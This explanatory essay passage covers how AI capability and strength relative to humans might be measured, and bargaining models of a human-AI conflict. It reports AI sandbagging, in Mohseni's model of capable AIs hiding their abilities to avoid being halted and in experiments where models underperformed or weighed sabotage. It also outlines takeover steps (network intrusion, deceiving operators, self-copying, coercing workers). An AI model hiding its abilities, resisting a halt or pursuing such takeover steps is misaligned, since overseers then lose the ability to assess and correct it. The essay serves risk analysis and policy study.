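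P(success) = h^k / (h^k + t^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same shape as the contest success function, with the task as the opponent. If h is 40 hours and k is 1, the AI has a 50% chance of completing a 40-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 10-hour one.

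The horizon measures difficulty, so an AI with a 40-hour horizon might finish a 40-hour task in much less time. A thousand separate one-hour problems would still count as one-hour tasks. The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks about that long, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

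Clark's *Import AI 455* reports that the horizon of the best model rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) gives METR's newest figures, from November 2026. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week, and the horizon of the best models is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

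#### How precise the horizon is

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, a horizon estimated at 40 hours could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, the same error would change the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

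The choice of tasks also affects the estimated growth rate. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. This raised the implied annual growth from 4.6-fold to nearly 7-fold.

The longest tasks cause the most trouble, because there are few of them and METR often has to estimate how long people would take. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR added longer tasks in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), but Faisal writes that the human times for these are mostly estimates too.

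Equal multiples of the horizon may not be equal steps in ability either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which is an example of the unequal steps Lewis complained about.

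#### What the horizon leaves out

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether they were completed successfully. In the example at the start, the horizon would help to estimate the AI's score of 10 in cyber attack but not its other three scores. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

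The November update also tested judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier were clearly below it, so judgment is improving as well.

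Success on companies' own work also lags far behind what benchmark scores imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, Faisal gives the internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

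Some of that gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR's human testers are new to each task, and a task that takes a newcomer an hour might take an engineer who knows the code ten minutes. That difference could hardly explain a factor of 33 by itself. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean that success at real work lagged about a year and a half behind the benchmarks. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the lag could be longer.

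For a conflict, the relevant figure would probably lie between the two. An AI attacking an unfamiliar network has no more background knowledge than METR's testers, but it can't expect clear instructions or automatic feedback on whether it has succeeded.

### Epoch's index and its test on real work

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. A statistical model estimates how capable each AI is and how hard each benchmark is by finding the values that best explain all the scores at once:

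expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the AI's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. An AI therefore gets more credit for a good score on a hard benchmark, and it can be rated without taking every test. Nobody sets the weights by hand, but the result depends on which benchmarks people have built. The scale has no natural zero, so a score of 160 does not mean twice the capability of a score of 80.

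A combined score can hide the fact that the lower-scoring model is ahead in a particular area. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Mantell and Stewart gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166 in Epoch's October newsletter, so its score changed between the two publications by two points, as much as the overall gap between the two models.

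*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, by the industry analysts Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), found a similar pattern on a benchmark covering eleven fields, from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering. The analysts chose fields where they expect the best AI to matter most, while the makers of other benchmarks choose fields by their share of the economy, and that choice is itself a way of weighting the results.

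Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results against the standards it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of these standards on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if a person had submitted it. The same work therefore scores 65% if the results are averaged and zero if every part must be good enough.

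For example, in one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too little room to write, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Doing the rest of the experiment well could not make up for that mistake.

In Hong's November test of newer models, even the two that led Epoch's index did not meet the employee standard. The index ranks models against one another, so a model can lead it without being good enough to do a job.

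An average score on real work also depends on which tasks remain in the test. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Removing solved tasks keeps a test useful for comparing models but lowers the average. If a model scored 100% on one task and 60% on four others, removing the solved task would cut its average from 68% to 60%, even though the model hadn't changed.

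Clark deals with the flaws of individual benchmarks by looking at the trend across many of them. This works well if the flaws are unrelated, because they then tend to cancel out, but it doesn't help with a flaw that the benchmarks share. If nearly all benchmarks test work that a computer can check, adding twenty more like them won't show how good AI is at work that nobody can check quickly.

### Shares of computing power

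Computing power has an advantage over test scores, because twice as many identical chips provide twice as much computing power. An analyst can also add up different owners' chips and calculate each owner's share of the world total, much as the Composite Index does with steel.

But a share of chips measures resources, not how well anyone uses them. Beckley objected to counting people for the same reason. Suppose one company has 40% of the world's AI computing power and another has 10%, but the second company's models need only a fifth as much to do the same work. The second company can then do 25% more work than the first. Multiplying the quantity by a measure of efficiency, as Beckley's formula does, would help, though someone would have to estimate the efficiency.

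Comparing AI with humans this way is even harder, because different methods give very different results. By Epoch AI's brain-based method, all the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 would have matched at most a million human brains, or roughly one for every 8,000 people alive, which makes AI's share of the world's thinking look negligible. Epoch's estimates from token use imply that the same chips could do the work of tens of millions of people, comparable to the workforce of a large country.

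It is also unclear whether to count computing power as belonging to humans or to AI. Companies and governments own the chips, so AI's share is zero if we count by ownership. If the AI systems running on those chips all turned against their owners, AI's share might briefly be close to 100%. Computing power is therefore a better measure of the balance between companies or countries than between humans and AI. To use it to compare humans and AI, we would also have to estimate how much of it people could take back, and how quickly.

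### Keeping the measures separate

Instead of combining the measures, one could publish them as a profile, like the table at the start. A profile makes some important changes easier to see. If the AI's physical production rose from 0.1 to 1, humans would lose their largest lead, but the arithmetic mean would rise only from 3.4 to 3.6. A government deciding whether to let AI run robot factories would want to see the production figure on its own.

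A profile also suits AI systems whose abilities are very uneven. After using Fable 5.2, Mollick judged it nearly as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but still well behind people at parts of many tasks (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). Mollick adds that the gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors. A profile with only four entries could miss these gaps, but listing four hundred would make it nearly impossible to read.

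Even a short profile is harder to use than a single estimate, partly because the conflict models need one strength for each side. People who see a profile will also combine the numbers in their heads, and may give the most weight to whichever number supports what they already believe. A company that wants to deploy its AI can point to the 0.1 in production, and a campaigner who wants to stop it can point to the 10 in cyber attack. A published formula at least lets other people see the weights and object to them.

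One compromise is to set a separate limit for each dimension. For example, a government could review its plans as soon as an AI passed 1 in either production or robustness, whatever its other scores were. This would cause more false alarms. If each of four measures had a 10% chance of wrongly crossing its limit in a given year, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm that year would be about 34%.

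## How wrong a threshold estimate could be

A false alarm wastes time and money, but humans could lose control of an AI if they miss a threshold it has crossed. How often each error happens depends on how wrong estimates can be, and in which direction. Miscounting chips can make either side look stronger than it is. Old data, and AIs that hide their abilities, usually make AI look weaker than it is.

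### How small errors grow

Suppose analysts judge that an AI and a human coalition are equally strong, but they could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The AI might have anything from a third of the coalition's strength to three times as much. In the contest success function with a decisiveness of m = 2, its chance of winning therefore ranges from 10% to 90%:

(1/3)² / ((1/3)² + 1²) = 0.1  and  3² / (3² + 1²) = 0.9

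The table shows what the same threefold error does to the AI's chance in other cases.

| Best estimate | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally strong | 25–75% | 10–90% | 1–99% |
| AI 3 times as strong | 50–90% | 50–99% | 50% to over 99% |
| AI 10 times as strong | 77–97% | 92% to over 99% | over 99% |

The error matters most when the sides are evenly matched. If analysts estimate that the AI is ten times as strong as the coalition, they can be wrong by a factor of three and still know who would probably win.

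Getting within a factor of three would be a remarkable achievement, because an AI's strength depends on several uncertain inputs, such as the number of copies, their speed, their skill and the share of the world's machines they control. Suppose analysts multiply four such inputs together, and call the factors by which each could be wrong e₁ to e₄. If the errors are independent, the factor E by which the product could be wrong is given by:

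(log E)² = (log e₁)² + (log e₂)² + (log e₃)² + (log e₄)²

If four inputs are each uncertain by a factor of ten and their errors are independent, their product is uncertain by a factor of 100. To know the product to within a factor of three, analysts would need to know each input to within a factor of about 1.7. If all four inputs are off by a factor of ten in the same direction, perhaps because one misleading benchmark affected them all, the product is wrong by a factor of 10,000. Published estimates of the number of copies alone differ by a factor of nearly 20,000, partly because they cover different computers.

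The faster AI's relative strength grows, the less an error in estimating it shifts the date when the two sides are equally strong. A threefold error shifts that date by only about six months if AI's relative strength doubles every four months, but by more than three years if it doubles every two years. However, fast growth also gives humans less time to act on the estimate.

### Estimates that arrive late

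Testing a model, writing up the results and having them reviewed can take months, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. If its relative strength doubles every four months, a six-month-old estimate is too low by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. If the old estimate rated the two sides equally strong, the AI's chance of winning at m = 2 would now be 89% instead of 50%.

Outside reviews have taken nearly that long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed with Anthropic that its models of July 15 had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but concluded that they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anyone who waited for the review learned this almost four months late. At the same rate of growth, AI's strength would have nearly doubled by then.

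Outsiders' estimates also lag behind because leading companies have internal systems that are more capable than the public ones, as the second International AI Safety Report notes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Analysts can correct for a known delay by multiplying the old estimate by the expected growth, but the correction depends heavily on the growth rate. For a six-month delay, they would multiply by 2.8 if strength doubled every four months and by 4 if it doubled every three.

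### AIs that hide what they can do

No such correction works if the AI did badly on the test on purpose. Mohseni shows that a rule for halting capable AIs could give all of them a reason to do so. Suppose humans test each AI and halt it if they learn that it is highly capable. A capable AI then gains from hiding its ability if:

cost of hiding < (1 − η)V

V is what the AI would gain by continuing, and η is the probability that the evaluators detect the concealment. If V is 100 and the evaluators catch 40% of attempts, hiding is worthwhile for the AI whenever it gives up less than 60 to do so. If they catch 95%, hiding is worthwhile only when the AI gives up less than 5.

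The result also requires that highly capable AIs are not too common. If most AIs were highly capable, humans would halt the ones with low scores too, and hiding would achieve nothing. Mohseni also assumes that an AI's capability is unrelated to its alignment (how much it cares about humans).

Under these conditions, every highly capable AI hides its ability in any equilibrium where nobody acts at random. If humans thought before the test that 10% of AIs were highly capable, they should therefore still see a 10% chance that an AI with a low score is highly capable. Hiding isn't a sign of bad intentions, because an aligned AI might want to keep running for the good it expects to do. The argument doesn't apply to an AI that is content to be halted, since it gains nothing by continuing to run.

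Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt an AI only on its capability. If good evidence of its aims could prevent a halt, an aligned AI would have less reason to hide, though a misaligned one would have a reason to fake the evidence.

Existing models have some of the abilities that hiding would require. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. During one test, OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its reasoning about whether to sabotage itself to get deployed. These situations were staged, and models that attempted this kind of deception usually made basic mistakes or got caught. The experiments show that models can underperform on purpose, but not how often they do it unprompted.

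In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed for METR Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of their training or the company's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

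If limited capability is the main reason for thinking a model is safe, the conclusion is only as reliable as the capability tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its argument that models might have stronger hidden capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

A weak AI could instead gain by exaggerating its strength, if humans would attack a weak AI but negotiate with a strong one. The direction of the error therefore depends on what the AI thinks people will do with the result.

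### When the two sides disagree about the odds

An AI and its human opponents could also misjudge the same contest in different ways, which could start a war that neither side wants. The political scientist James Fearon set out this reasoning in 1995, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein applied it to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*

In Fearon's model, two sides can fight over something or agree to divide it. Suppose it is worth 1, both sides think the AI has a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cause combined losses of 0.2. Before those losses, the AI expects 0.6 from a war and humans expect 0.4. After them, the two sides expect 0.8 in total, so there is some way to divide the full 1 that both prefer to fighting.

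Now suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and humans put theirs at 0.6. These add up to 1.3, so at least one side is mistaken. After subtracting the combined costs of 0.2, the two sides together expect 1.1 from a war. No division of 1 can give both what they expect, so they fight. In general, a deal is impossible if the two estimates add up to more than 1 plus the combined costs.

The disagreement doesn't have to be large. At m = 2, a side that gives itself a 70% chance of winning believes it is about 1.5 times as strong as its opponent, and one that gives itself a 60% chance believes it is about 1.2 times as strong. The AI and the humans therefore disagree about their relative strength by less than a factor of two, which is far less than the uncertainty in most of the inputs. A more destructive war would leave more room for error. If it cost 0.8, they could still agree on a deal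 even if each side believed it had an 85% chance of winning.

Goldstein gives several reasons why an AI's strength would be unusually hard to judge. Nobody knows how to turn a benchmark score into a chance of victory. There are no earlier wars between humans and AI to learn from, and much of the fighting might take place on computer networks. Some weapons would affect only one side. A biological weapon, for example, would not damage software. AI systems also behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations and can make decisions much faster than people.

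This uncertainty would not cause a war by itself. If both sides were equally unsure and each put its chance of winning at 50%, they could still make a deal. Goldstein acknowledges this, but expects them to disagree because an AI may analyse evidence very differently from people, and because each side may bluff. He also thinks many people will assume that AI can only be obedient. If humans put their own chance of winning at 100% and a war would cost 0.2, a deal is possible only if the AI puts its chance no higher than 20%.

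#### When strength is expected to change

Two sides that agree on their current odds of winning a war can still fight because they expect those odds to change. Suppose the AI now has a 30% chance of winning, and a war would do each side damage worth 0.1 of what is at stake. Humans can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting now. If they expect the AI's chance to rise to 80%, they can expect it to demand at least 0.7 later, leaving them at most 0.3. They may therefore attack first, unless the AI can bind itself to a better deal. If they expected its chance to rise only to 40%, they could hope for as much as 0.7 by waiting.

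An error in the predicted growth rate could therefore lead humans to start an unnecessary war. Goldstein's real example of a preventive attack is Israel's 1981 bombing of a nuclear reactor in Iraq, which was meant to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. He worries most about sudden jumps in AI's abilities, since gradual changes leave more time to bargain. An agreement to fit an AI with an off switch would be especially hard to reach because the agreement itself would change who was stronger.

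Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities better and capping their growth. His argument covers AI systems with roughly human levels of power. He does not think bargaining models apply to an AI vastly stronger than humans, because it would lose almost nothing by fighting. He compares this case to people stepping on anthills.

### Contests between unfamiliar opponents

People who expect an overwhelming AI advantage sometimes cite the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he took Tenochtitlan, the capital of an empire of millions. Anyone who had judged the threat by counting his soldiers would have badly underestimated it.

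But tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, many from the rival state of Tlaxcala, fought alongside the Spaniards in the final siege. A smallpox epidemic had already killed a large part of the capital's population, including the emperor Cuitláhuac. Before the epidemic, the Aztecs had driven Cortés out of the city and killed hundreds of his men.

These complications greatly change what the conquest implies about the value of better weapons. Suppose, in round numbers, that 900 Spaniards defeated a city with 100,000 defenders. If strengths add up, each Spaniard was worth at least 111 defenders. If 75,000 allies fought beside them, the Spaniards had to make up for only the other 25,000 defenders, or about 28 each. If smallpox had also disabled a quarter of the defenders, the allies alone would have matched the rest, and even a small contribution from the Spaniards would have been enough to win.

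The conquest is therefore weak evidence that a small group with better technology can defeat a whole civilisation by itself, and stronger evidence that such a group can win by exploiting its opponents' divisions. An AI that was good at persuasion might do the same. Famous victories are also a biased sample. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida with similar weapons, and only four survivors reached Mexico.

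#### The paradox of power

A count of each side's resources can also mislead because the weaker side may put a larger share of its resources into fighting. Jack Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. In his game, where players divide their resources between producing and fighting, a player with 5 units puts as much into fighting as a player with 10 because it has less production to give up.

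Fighting also narrows a much larger gap in resources. If one player has 10 units, the other has 1, and m = 1, the poorer player does best to spend everything on fighting, and the richer one does best to spend about 2.3 units. The tenfold advantage in resources becomes a 2.3-fold advantage in fighting effort, and the poorer player ends up with about 30% of the wealth. An opponent with 3.3 units could take half.

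Jones uses the game to explain why the poorer peoples around Rome had so much military power relative to their wealth. The paradox holds only if conflict is fairly indecisive. At m = 4, the player with 1 unit would get only about 6% of the wealth, less than its share of the resources.

In a conflict between humans and AI, an inventory of resources would overstate the strength of whichever side owned more if the other side committed a larger share of what it had. Humans own nearly everything today, so an inventory could make them look safer than they are, because an AI with little to lose might put all it had into the fight. If AI later owned most of the world's resources, the same inventory could make humans look weaker than they were.

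### How good past forecasts have been

Any estimate of when AI will reach a threshold is a forecast, and recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions about AI with eighteen months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen months.

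Todd's forecasts were faster than most, but he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% by September 2026, more than three years early. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet formally validated the result.

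If strength doubled every four months, an error of three years would make an estimate of relative strength too low by a factor of 512.

Errors were smaller in other comparisons. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But on Cybench, which tests hacking skills and so is more relevant to fighting strength, forecasters were 20 percentage points too low.

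Some forecasts also overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario AI 2027, and later raised this to about 75%. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

The record therefore gives little reason to add three years of progress to every estimate. Forecasters have underestimated AI's test performance more than its effect on the economy, and power depends on both. Forecasters can also learn from their mistakes. Todd says his forecasts improved once he stopped assuming that the recent speed-up would partly reverse, and once he treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 10% to 20%.

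AI might help with forecasting too. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But he says researchers still need to learn how well this carries over to other kinds of questions, including conditional ones. Whether a coalition would win if it tried to disable an AI is a conditional question, and if the coalition never tries, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right. People would also have to trust an AI to estimate a coalition's chances of defeating an AI.

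### No agreed threshold

Even with perfect measurements of AI's abilities, governments would not know how much ability is too much. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found no clear consensus on which capabilities an AI would need to cause a loss of control, which simpler abilities make up those capabilities, or how strong each would have to be. For example, the first International AI Safety Report and the European Union's code of practice both list deception and self-replication, but the report also lists persuasion and hacking.

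There is also little detailed work to base a threshold on. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 publications and found 40 scenarios involving loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage, which ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion.

Capabilities can also combine in ways that thresholds for individual capabilities don't capture. Suppose an AI needs to break into a network, deceive its operators and copy itself elsewhere, and has a 50% chance of succeeding at each step. Its chance of completing all three is 12.5%. If better training raises its chance at each step to 80%, its overall chance rises to 51%, about four times as high, although its chance at each step has less than doubled. Bengio, Clare and colleagues warn that even if experts agreed on thresholds, interactions like this could make it hard to tell when an AI had crossed them.

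These problems make short-term assurances difficult too. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to seize control. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over months, because AI research might suddenly speed up once AI does most of it. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of their evidence so that other scientists can judge it.

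### Deciding without a precise estimate

A decision may not require a precise estimate. Suppose a coalition has a strength of 200 and the best estimate of the AI's strength is 10, but the true figure could be as high as 50. Even at 50, the AI would have only about a 6% chance of winning at m = 2. A government willing to accept that risk would not need to know whether the AI's strength was 10 or 50. However, if the AI's strength doubled every four months, the upper limit would reach 200 in eight months, so this conclusion would not hold for long.

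An unreliable test can still give useful warning. Suppose 10% of AIs can break into a power company, and those AIs deliberately fail a test of this ability half the time. An AI that passes certainly has the ability, so people should act on that result. A failure is only mildly reassuring, because it lowers the chance that the AI has the ability from 10% to about 5%.

A warning level also has to be low enough to leave time for a response. If AI's strength doubles every four months and a government needs a year to prepare, it should set the warning at an eighth of the dangerous level. If its measurements could also be too low by a factor of three, it should set the warning at one twenty-fourth. Governments would still have to agree roughly on the dangerous level, but an error in it would matter less with a margin that large.

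Removal tests avoid some of these problems because they don't require anyone to predict a fight. They may also be harder to fake. An AI can fail an exam on purpose, but it cannot easily hide the thousands of people who maintain the power stations it uses. If they all went on strike and the data centres kept running, that would be a clear warning. But an AI that still needed these workers might take control by forcing them to keep working.

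Stix and colleagues propose limiting the aspects of an AI's deployment that people can control directly. Before deploying an AI, an organisation would ask how critical its role is, what tools and resources it could use, and what it has permission to do. The organisation would then grant only what the task requires. An AI that schedules hospital shifts, for instance, might need to read the staff calendar but not to send money. These limits make sense whether the AI is weak or strong, although a very persuasive AI might talk people into loosening them.

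### Whether uncertainty justifies restrictions

Bengio, Clare and colleagues argue that governments face an evidence dilemma. If governments act too early, they may lock in measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

The case for acting early rests partly on the fact that estimates are more likely to understate AI's power than overstate it. Delay and concealment both make AI look weaker than it is, and recent forecasts have underestimated the pace of progress more often than they have overestimated it. A loss of control might also be permanent, whereas a government can usually lift an unnecessary restriction. Waiting does further harm if humans are losing leverage. Mohseni recommends binding AI to future terms while humans can still halt its development, because a stronger AI could demand better terms for itself.

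The objection is that this reasoning could justify restricting any technology that somebody could connect with human extinction. Suppose a restriction costs 2% of a year's output, and losing control would be as bad as losing 100 years' output. The restriction is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing control by just 0.02 percentage points, a change far too small to measure. If someone values the loss at a million years' output, a reduction of one in 50 million is enough.

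Restrictions might also increase the danger. If careful countries stop developing AI and careless ones continue, the careless ones may take the lead. A halt could also give an AI a reason to hide its abilities or strike first. Suppose a restriction has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is then 0.02 percentage points, a fifth of what it would be if the restriction were certain to lower the risk.

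This objection is strongest against expensive, long-lasting bans. Supporters of such a ban should have to show that it would reduce the danger, not just that the danger might exist. The objection is much weaker against practising shutdowns, keeping track of chips or training people to run the power grid without AI, because these measures cost little and would be useful across a wide range of estimates. A government could also let an expensive restriction lapse after a year unless the evidence for it had improved, though an AI could then wait for the restriction to end.
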